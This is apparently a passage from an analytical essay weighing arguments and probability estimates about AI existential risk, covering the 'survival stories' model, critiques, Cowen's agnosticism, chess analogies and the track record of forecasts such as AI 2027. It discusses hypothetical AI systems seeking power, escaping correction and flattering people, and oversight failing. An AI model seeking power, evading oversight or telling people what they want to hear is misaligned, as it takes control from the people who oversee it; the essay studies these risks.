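A more systematic version of the reversal comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from a two-premise argument. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In any future where humanity survives, at least one of these premises is false, and the paper divides such futures into four groups:

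- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare the four to layers of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only if something passes through all the layers. They then give reasons to doubt each one. AI has improved quickly and attracts much money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need the whole world to agree, even though each country would gain from advanced AI. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources and come into conflict with them over attempts to control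 AI. More powerful systems also need more reliable oversight, but there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

One aim of this approach is to shift the burden of proof. A story of destruction is easy to call speculative, but expecting humanity to survive also relies on a claim about the future. Cappelen and colleagues want optimists to say which layer will hold, and why.

That is a fair demand, but the calculation also multiplies probabilities. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that each of the other three fails given that the layers before it have failed. If each of these four probabilities is 90 percent, the chance of destruction is about 66 percent. If each is 50 percent, it is about 6 percent, and if each is one-third, it is about 1 percent.

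So an optimist doesn't have to be nearly certain about any single layer to get a low total risk. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. This is more convincing if a 1 percent risk counts as significant, as it surely does when the outcome is the destruction of humanity, but it is less convincing as an argument that destruction is likely. Their model also has the weakness Yudkowsky warned about, because a reader who gives each layer a middling probability will get a small total whether or not that total is right.

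### Criticism of the survival stories

Marco Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the total risk should be higher than it first appears, because the layers depend on each other. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably use AI to monitor AI, which works only if the monitoring systems are aligned. Grossi supposes that half of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, so if alignment fails, that chance falls from 50 to 25 percent. With the other three layers still at 50 percent, the total risk rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent.

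The correction changes only one conditional probability in the formula. Grossi also describes how an attempt at one layer could weaken another. In this scenario, an accident leads governments to cut off funding for AI research, but somebody builds powerful AI anyway. By then, oversight methods are out of date because few people have worked on them. Estimating how likely a ban is to fail, and then how likely oversight is to fail, will give the wrong answer if the second estimate ignores the attempted ban's effects.

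A different problem could make the total too high. The four survival stories may not be the only ones, and nobody can say how likely the unknown ones are. Grossi shows that the result depends heavily on what we assume about them. Adding one layer for all the unknown stories, with a 50 percent chance of working, halves the risk to about 3 percent. Adding four unknown stories, each with a 50 percent chance, lowers it to below 0.4 percent. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing any particular number for the unknown stories.

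One can also read this as a warning against assigning a 50 percent chance whenever one has no information. Splitting the unknown layer into four raises its combined chance of working from 50 to 94 percent, though nobody has learned how any of the four would work. Grossi's own increase for oversight relies on the same kind of even split, and he acknowledges that the principle behind it is controversial.

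In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Leonard Dung also worries that some survival stories may be missing. One example he gives is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where aligned ones restrain the misaligned ones. Since there may be other omissions, he treats the probability of catastrophe estimated from survival stories as an upper bound. The traditional method of listing premises for a disaster gives a lower bound, because it may leave out routes to disaster. Dung recommends using the two methods together.

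Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and would add Dung's example as a fifth story. But they are not sure that a world with many AI systems would be much safer. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, and the need to be safe might make the aligned ones weaker. They also doubt that their estimate is much too high. By analogy, a list of the usual reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, probably includes the one that will keep him away.

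The comparison with a party is too favourable, because people have been to many parties and know why guests fail to turn up, but nobody has watched a civilisation deal with extremely powerful AI. Dung's proposal to combine the methods also needs care, because the two estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Carlsmith's estimate is for permanent disempowerment by 2070. *AI Survival Stories* covers a few thousand years, and its definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not mere political control by AI. A lower bound on one is therefore not automatically a lower bound on the other, and both are true bounds only if the conditional probabilities that go into them are right.

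Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* challenges the reasons for doubting one layer, alignment. Svarc points out that a conflict of goals doesn't have to end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and rarely wipe each other out. He accepts that power is useful for many purposes, so AI systems with very different goals might all want some of it, but he argues that it doesn't follow that they would want as much as possible. A father needs some resources to care for his children, but that doesn't mean he should spend his life seeking more. Svarc argues that to make alignment look unlikely, one would have to show that for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity.

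In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they claimed only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. They add that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, and that humans may be unable to deter a much stronger AI. They also divide Svarc's point into three questions: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. This is a sensible way to continue the argument, but it shows how little the original four layers had settled. The disagreement about alignment has become a disagreement about three more probabilities, two of which depend on facts about AI systems that don't yet exist.

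Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that the model fits sudden disasters better than gradual ones. She compares the gradual kind to a financial crisis, where banks slowly become more fragile until a shock brings down the whole system. AI could similarly weaken politics, the economy and the military as people come to use it everywhere. A technical plateau might then not prevent disaster, because existing AI systems would be enough to cause it. She also wants the definition of existential risk to cover a future in which people survive but live very badly.

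The paper grants that its definition excludes such a future but considers it unlikely, since competition for resources that pushed people down to bare subsistence would probably push them below it. It also answers that its long time span already allows for gradual disasters. If fairly weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, that AI would count as "extremely powerful" by the paper's definition, so there would have been no technical plateau. This makes the model consistent, but a plateau now requires progress to stop before AI can do fatal damage by any route, including a slow one, rather than just before AI outperforms people. A reader who had given the plateau a 50 percent chance with sudden disasters in mind ought to lower that estimate.

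Two critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, think that unrest over rapid automation is the most likely way to get a ban on AI research. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they doubt this, because the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England and discontented workers in one country have little influence on policy in another. They did mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that originated in worries about automation. Here too the two sides can agree about the layers of safety and still disagree about how likely one of them is to work.

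### Adding up routes to disaster

Defenders of the general case often reply to the critic's chain by listing many routes to the same disaster. Such a list can inflate the estimated probability of disaster, just as a chain can shrink it. Someone might name twelve mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and give each a 3 percent chance, for a total of 36 percent. But few people can tell a 3 percent chance from a 0.3 percent chance by intuition, and if the smaller figure is right, the total is under 4 percent. Often a speaker gives no numbers and says only that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which leaves the audience to supply the probabilities.

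Adding up the probabilities of different routes to disaster overstates the risk when the routes overlap. "AI escapes human control" and "AI takes over critical infrastructure" may be two descriptions of the same event, and adding both would count it twice. The correct total subtracts the probability that both happen. Many routes also depend on the same earlier condition, such as the existence of powerful systems with harmful aims. If that condition fails, listing more things such systems might do adds nothing to the risk.

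Another argument for optimism is that, when we are uncertain about the steps, the average risk can be much higher than the risk in most of the possible cases. Suppose again that disaster needs four steps and that each has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, but that the steps have no shared cause, so knowing one step's probability doesn't help us estimate the others. There are 16 equally likely combinations. All four steps are probable in only one of them, where the risk is 66 percent. In 11 of them, at least two steps are improbable and the risk is below 1 percent. The average risk across all 16 is about 6 percent.

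This is a good reason to find out which kind of world we are in, since a few facts about the steps might show that the danger is very small or very large. But someone who has to act before finding out still faces an average risk of 6 percent, nearly all of it from the minority of dangerous worlds. The result also depends on the steps being unrelated. With the shared cause from the earlier example, half of the worlds are almost perfectly safe, and the average risk is 33 percent. Carlsmith found a related limitation in his own estimate when he tried drawing the probability of each premise at random from a range, which failed to capture some of the correlations between the premises.

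### Disagreements about particular steps

The number of steps in an argument doesn't show how likely disaster is, because it depends on how someone chooses to write the argument. Carlsmith gets about 5 percent with six premises and about 5 percent with three. Bentham's Bulldog lists ways to be saved and gets a low risk of catastrophe, while Soares lists things that must go right and gets a high one. It also doesn't matter whether the list is of disasters or of escapes, since denying any premise in the case for disaster describes a way to escape it. Carlsmith's premises, rewritten as reasons for optimism, give a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which is the same estimate.

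The answer depends on the conditional probabilities. Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagree most clearly about whether ordinary training will produce AI with acceptable aims. The blogger thinks that rewarding a system for behaviour people like will probably make it into something people like, and that today's friendly models are evidence of this. Harms thinks that such training also rewards telling people what they want to hear, and that current models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. If Harms persuaded the blogger to lower both of his estimates for alignment from 70 to 30 percent, the same five stages would give a 14 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 2.6 percent. If the blogger persuaded Carlsmith to lower the probability of his third premise from 40 to 10 percent, Carlsmith's original total would fall from about 5 percent to just over 1 percent.

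## Can an outcome be foreseen when the path to it cannot?

Carlsmith, Soares and Bentham's Bulldog all put probabilities on the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built. According to the predictability form of the objection, nobody has good grounds for such probabilities. If that is right, it hardly matters whether the three writers multiply them correctly.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

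Cowen (2023) writes that most living Americans have known only American dominance abroad and an absence of truly radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, and he thinks almost nobody, optimist or pessimist, is ready for it.

Cowen's main evidence is that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests it contributed to Europe's wars of religion. People can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but he thinks nobody is good at predicting even the medium term. He concludes that “all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely”, and that it is a mistake to argue with predictions of catastrophe on their own terms.

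Cowen also argues that thoughtful people become convinced of such predictions because it is easier to destroy than to create, and much easier to describe an explosion than to describe how a whole society will adapt to something new. A person who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they continue. He calls the result an “illusion of predictability”.

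Cowen argues that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI, because American dominance is already under strain and technology is going to change. This is his answer to the objection that nobody should go ahead with AI without knowing whether it can end safely. He thinks people should at least get something in return for the uncertainty, and he expects great benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks. He would also rather the United States led its development than China.

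The end of the old stability doesn't make every replacement for it equally risky, so people can still ask for a safer one. Cowen's advice also depends on his own forecasts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that attempts at international cooperation will fail. If he defended his optimism by citing a long history of beneficial inventions rather than a specific scenario, he would be predicting an outcome without knowing the path to it, which is what his opponents also claim to do.

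### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Cowen says that at some point a person's inner Hayekian, or perhaps Popperian, has to take over. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the relevant argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to have discovered the laws of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, because a person who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

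Popper's argument applies well to AI. Anyone who could describe exactly how a future training method will work would already have invented it. Whether people learn to align powerful systems also depends on discoveries they haven't made yet. If he is right, nobody can show scientifically whether researchers will make those discoveries in time.

Popper accepted, however, that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions. He ruled out only predictions of developments that new knowledge might influence. For example, an economist can predict that a very low cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats without predicting whether any government will impose such a cap.

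Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of conditional prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, whether today's language models will lead to it, or what steps it would take to kill people. They claim that if somebody builds it with anything like today's methods, people won't be able to control it, and everyone will die. Because the prediction assumes methods like today's, it doesn't depend on the future discoveries that Popper thought unpredictable. But it no longer applies if the methods change enough, and nobody can say whether they will.

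### From ignorance to safety

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. He thinks people made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive. Something could happen soon even if we have no idea when it will happen.

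Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but hardly anyone would find that uncertainty reassuring. He then considers three ways Cowen might conclude from uncertainty that the risk is low.

Cowen might be relying on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture, and none killed humanity, so the rate is about 0 percent. Alexander replies that a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and wiped out its predecessor each time, which makes the rate about 100 percent. Readers of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" because each side can always answer with another comparison.

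Neither comparison is very good. Even if AI were a typical invention, a hundred harmless inventions would not show that the risk is zero. If each had carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving all hundred. Any record we can examine also excludes inventions that killed everyone, however likely they were. Alexander's alternative has a weakness too, because *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus* or try to make it safe.

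Which comparison fits better depends on what AI turns out to be. AI resembles earlier inventions if it remains something people use, but it has more in common with a new species if it pursues its own aims and outperforms people at nearly everything. The two sides disagree about which of these it will be, so they can't settle the matter with a base rate.

Alternatively, Cowen might mean that catastrophe has a probability of 1 percent because it is only one of a hundred possibilities. But the possibilities on such a list needn't be equally specific or equally likely. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens could be scientists or missionaries, need uranium for their reactor, or prefer to live on Venus. Adding more possibilities to the list would lower the calculated probability of catastrophe without making the starship any safer.

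Cowen is right that any detailed story about AI is improbable, because of the conjunction rule. But he also calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, “just like every other future you might be trying to imagine”. Existential catastrophe includes every story that ends in one, so it can be likely even if each story is improbable. Either it happens or it doesn't, and those two outcomes can't both be improbable.

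Alexander finally considers the reading that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He recalls doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done a study. He argues that without proof either way, we have to make a best guess. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent and asks Cowen for a number too.

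Cowen's point about the illusion of predictability is separate from these three readings and better than any of them. If people who think about a new technology long enough become pessimistic whether or not it is dangerous, then their pessimism is poor evidence of danger. But this argument only removes a reason for worry, and doesn't show that the technology is safe. Cowen also gives no examples of people who reasoned their way into a mistaken fear of an earlier technology.

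### Alexander's 50 percent

Alexander says we should answer 50 percent when we are completely uncertain, as when somebody asks whether bloxors are greeblic and we have no idea what either word means. Anyone who gives a different number must have a further reason.

Suppose we learn only that every bloxor is red, blue or green. If we give every wholly unknown claim a probability of 50 percent, then red, blue and green each get 50 percent, for an impossible total of 150 percent. We could instead divide the probability evenly, which gives each colour a third. But if someone then points out that red bloxors may be light or dark, and we divide evenly among light red, dark red, blue and green, the chance of red goes back up to 50 percent, even though we still haven't seen a bloxor.

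The same thing happens with AI. An even split between extinction and survival gives extinction a probability of 50 percent, but if survival is divided into people flourishing and people living on in worse conditions, an even split among the three outcomes gives extinction 33 percent. Alexander found this fault in the list of alien motives, and it also affected Grossi's attempt to allow for unknown ways to survive.

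Alexander might say that his rule is only for claims about which we know nothing, including how they relate to other claims. That would avoid the bloxor problem, but it would also make the rule useless for AI, because we do know something about how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave. His 33 percent doesn't come from the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot. His demand that people argue for their numbers is reasonable, but it has to apply to 50 percent too.

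### Broad predictions about fire and industry

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to Cowen passage by passage. He agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology, and even about GPT-4, the most advanced language model OpenAI had released at the time. He disagrees about AI that is much smarter than people, which he thinks will no longer be merely a tool.

Mowshowitz also doubts that earlier changes were so hard to foresee in outline. Someone who watched the first humans use fire could have guessed that they would control more of nature, multiply, and gradually destroy things that other animals value. Early in the Industrial Revolution, someone could have guessed that the countries that mastered industry would dominate those that didn't. Both predictions would have been roughly right, even without dates or steps.

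His prediction about AI is meant to be equally broad. He expects that something smarter and faster than people, which can copy itself, will by default gain control of the future, because somebody will give it a goal and control helps to achieve almost any goal. He thinks this conclusion doesn't depend on most of the detailed assumptions in stories about AI. He regards disaster as the default outcome, though not a certain one.

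The examples of fire and industry are weaker evidence than they seem, because Mowshowitz chose them knowing how events turned out. An observer of the first fires might have made ten broad predictions and got two right. We would need a record of predictions written down in advance, including those that failed, to know how reliable such predictions are.

He also argues that a true agnostic should expect the worst. Most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value, and most possible minds don't share human values, so a future picked without any knowledge would probably be bad. This argument has the same problem as the 50 percent rule, because the answer depends on how one counts possible minds. Developers also don't pick minds at random. They train systems on human writing and reward them for answers people approve of, which must narrow the range. Whether it narrows the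 range enough depends on the training, so we can't settle it by assuming we know nothing.

### Lottery tickets, ice cubes and chess

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general reply in the introduction to their book, which Quirk quotes at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* They distinguish "hard calls", such as which numbers will come up in a lottery, from "easy calls", such as that your ticket won't win. If an ice cube drops into hot water, nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. They write that successful forecasting means finding the parts of the future that are easy calls.

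The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on the book's website uses the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than any human. We would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. Similarly, as AI systems get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach “whatever destination they were steering toward”.

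These examples show that Cowen can't infer that an outcome is unpredictable just because the path is. But in each of them we know something else that makes up for not knowing the path. With the lottery, we know how many combinations there are and that each is equally likely. With the ice cube, we know from physics that nearly all the ways the molecules could move end in a melted cube. In chess, we know that the stronger player chooses moves to win.

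Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains what this last kind of prediction requires. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, but he expects Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster. He writes that he can predict the win “because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals”. Similarly, if a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't guess a single turn, but he expects to arrive and would expect the same if the friend lived in a different part of town. To make that prediction, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

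### What the player wants

People disagree about what goals a future AI system would have. Suppose Kasparov is playing a child, and we don't know whether he wants to win, to let the child win, or to arrange a draw. He is good enough to do any of these, so we can predict that he will get the result he wants, but not which result that will be. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would probably get its way. The analogy therefore gives no reason to expect harm unless we already have a reason to think that the system's aims are harmful.

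Adler divides the book's argument into three claims: a superintelligence built with today's techniques will have goals its makers did not intend, it will achieve those goals best if thriving humans no longer exist, and it will be capable enough to cause everyone's death. The chess analogy supports only the claim about capability.

Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure of that claim, provided the two claims about goals are true. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that both claims about goals are true, the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone is 9.5 percent. At 50 percent it is 47.5 percent, and at 90 percent it is 85.5 percent. Facts about chess don't help the reader choose between these figures, because they aren't evidence for or against the claims about goals.

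Quirk is in roughly this position. He agrees that AI will greatly exceed human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its creators. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats the book's thesis as depending on open questions. Quirk thinks nobody should build superintelligence whether the chance of disaster is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and Adler says that even 1 or 2 percent would be outlandish to tolerate if anything can be done about it. Those are serious reasons for caution, but they depend on how much is at stake and don't make human extinction easy to predict.

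Yudkowsky and Soares do offer separate support for the claims about goals, including an argument from evolution. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they ate food rich in fat and sugar, but an alien watching them could hardly have predicted that their descendants would like such food best frozen, as ice cream. Training might leave an AI system with aims just as surprising. In this argument, unpredictability is a reason for concern, because nobody can be confident that a system's aims will be safe without knowing what they will be.

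But surprising aims need not be harmful. Adler observes that our evolved tastes often resemble what one would have expected, and ice cream contains plenty of fat and sugar. An AI system whose aims were only that far from the intended ones might be tolerable, but it might not be if it had the power to replace whatever people value with something it slightly preferred.

The book's other argument, as Grace outlines it, is that a great many aims would give a system a reason to seek power. The book says it would have been easy to predict in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, since a queen helps with almost any plan for winning. But this prediction also relied on knowing that the programs would try to win, and good players do give up a queen when it leads to checkmate. Svarc's objection that a use for some power is not a reason to take all of it also still applies.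 To strengthen the argument, defenders need evidence about the aims that training produces, and the most direct evidence is the behaviour of existing systems.

### The rules and the starting position

Chess also has fixed rules, so a player can't add pieces or unplug the opponent halfway through. People can do such things to an AI system, at least while it is weak. But an AI system might find moves that people don't know are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win with technology as strange to us as guns were to the Aztecs. The real world is more open-ended, which makes the result less certain than in a chess game but doesn't clearly favour either side.

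A chess game also starts with equal sides. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers AlphaZero, a chess program that easily beats grandmasters from the normal position. The post estimates that playing without a queen would lower AlphaZero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,500 to about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated around 2,500 should win comfortably. The 1,500 figure comes from adding up the estimated value of pawns, not from actual games, but a large enough starting disadvantage can outweigh greater skill. A very capable AI system would start without factories, an army or legal authority. How long it stayed at that disadvantage would depend partly on how much work and power people gave it.

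Even easy calls sometimes fail, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Their example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke apart in the air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death. A single exception doesn't discredit easy calls. It is harder to know how often people mistake a hard call for an easy one, and a book's examples can't show this because its authors chose them.

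The book's title predicts that everyone dies, but AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents losing control of superhuman AI by default as the easy prediction. Loss of control is more likely than extinction because a system could escape correction and still leave most people alive. Someone who accepts the weaker prediction therefore needs a further argument to conclude that everyone dies.

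### What a consistent agnostic should believe

An agnostic has no more reason to expect safety than disaster. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre makes a case for concern that doesn't depend on a particular scenario. Lovre argues that AI is likely to change every part of life very quickly, and that such change is hard to steer, especially when powerful countries, companies and AI systems have different goals. The result could therefore be very bad for people, though Lovre deliberately doesn't say how likely this is. The premise about rapid change is a forecast, but Cowen largely shares it. He calls AI a truly major, transformational advance and expects it to upset most people's plans.

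An agnostic also has trouble defending a very low estimate. Suppose a critic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, but admits a one in ten chance that evidence over the next few years will justify an estimate of 20 percent. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the critic might later hold, weighted by their probabilities, so it should be at least 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. To hold an estimate as low as 0.1 percent, the critic would have to be nearly certain that no such evidence will appear.

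The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who gives humanity a 1 percent chance of survival can't consistently think there is a 10 percent chance that a discovery in alignment will raise it to 50 percent, since that possibility alone makes the chance of survival at least 5 percent.

A stricter agnostic might refuse to assign probabilities to events like these, as some of Popper's followers do. That position is consistent, but it is not quite Cowen's, because "pretty unlikely" is a judgement of probability. Someone with the stricter view can't dismiss a danger as improbable, and needs another way to decide what to do about it.

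If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, the effects of banning it are also hard to foresee. In an interview that he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that worried people are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. He is right to ask what people would lose under a restriction, but a risk can be far from certain and still be large. Lovre's own suggestions mostly avoid the problem. They include governments and AI companies that can respond sensibly to surprises, a much deeper understanding of the technology, and peace and the rule of law. Cowen's support for alignment research is consistent with these suggestions, since people can want to understand better how to direct AI without knowing what it will do.

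## How well have specific forecasts about AI done?

Since 2021, a few people have published forecasts about AI that are detailed enough to check, which gives us one way to test Cowen's doubts about foresight. The best of these forecasts did well for several years on what AI systems would be able to do. They did worse on how governments and the public would react, and nobody can yet check their predictions of catastrophe.

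### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gives each of the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 a pace, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth that much by October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third.

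Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Across all 15, progress averaged 75 percent of the predicted pace, with a median of 84 percent. The graders thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they combined the results by category and got between 58 and 66 percent, which they rounded to 65. They deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method, but the gap between the two results shows how much the grade depends on the weighting.

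Progress was slowest where many people expected it to be fast. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, but the best system scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue rate, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors acknowledge that a long passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it. They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now put the lead at two months at most.

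In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with about 75 as their working figure. Part of the rise from 65 to 75 percent comes from a change in which predictions they graded, not from faster progress. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace.

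Their biggest error was predicting that the public would care more about AI, since the survey they used showed no increase. They also called the scenario's account of mid-2026 more of a miss. China had not merged its AI projects, as far as they could tell, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain.

### Ahead of schedule, or a hundred times too optimistic

The authors published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so anyone can check these grades. Outsiders who have compared the scenario with reality disagree about its accuracy. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. He notes that in the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. For the overall pace,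 however, he relies on the authors' own figure of 70 to 90 percent.

In November 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down, AI systems will be able to replace a team of the best human researchers.

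This evidence comes from one company, and outsiders can't fully check it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Other data point the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles their staff's real research tasks. At Google, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length was 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for faulty or ambiguous requests. He calculates that AI 2027 overestimated the length of tasks AI could complete at this success rate by a factor of more than 100. Some gap was expected because METR times its test tasks with generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but that explains only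 part of the difference.

METR and Naam could both be right, because AI can speed up research as an assistant well before it can finish long projects by itself. METR found that people still direct the work at Anthropic. But in the later chapters of AI 2027, AI systems do the research with little human help, and Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that this is close. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

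The forecasters' own dates have also moved a lot. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding later moved to late 2029, and by April 2026 it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, even the team's most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November below 4 percent. If the acceleration is real, the people who had studied the question most closely did not foresee it three months ahead. That is good evidence for Cowen's view of dates, even if 2027 turns out to be the right year.

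### An essay from 2021

Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote another year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like". He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It described models that would write "notes to self" before answering and groups of models that would check one another's work. Both are now common and are known as "chain of thought" and "agent frameworks".

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share that were completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. This decline fits Cowen's claim that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, but the results are still much better than one would expect if nobody could see three years ahead. The grades are one outsider's judgement,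 and the predictions were not equally hard.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots, but the number is already in the billions. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories. He also thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, maths and web research instead.

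His largest miss was predicting a flood of AI propaganda, with liberals and conservatives ending up on separate internets. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to side with the left when moderating online debate, and he assumed that this would continue and provoke a backlash. Instead, companies did less of it, and some switched sides.

Another detailed forecast was also wrong about politics. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* assumed that a country could gain a lasting advantage by keeping its algorithms and models secret. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* finds that capable AI spread instead, with freely available models only months behind the best.

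Kokotajlo's essay is a poor basis for judging forecasting in general, because it became famous partly for being right. *Introducing AI 2027* used it to recommend him, joking that he “got it all right” before listing several dates he got wrong. Many bold predictions from the same period failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. It also lists a forecaster who gave a 60 percent chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, but no OpenAI model did.

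Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He thinks AI 2027 forecasts less far ahead than his earlier work but predicts more technological changes, including AI that takes over AI research. His accurate predictions about chatbots and agents are therefore limited evidence for the later part of AI 2027.

### A growth curve that speeds up by assumption

AI 2027 came with a model that estimated when AI would outperform human programmers. In June 2025, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's assumptions and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the critique concerns the model's curve for time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person.

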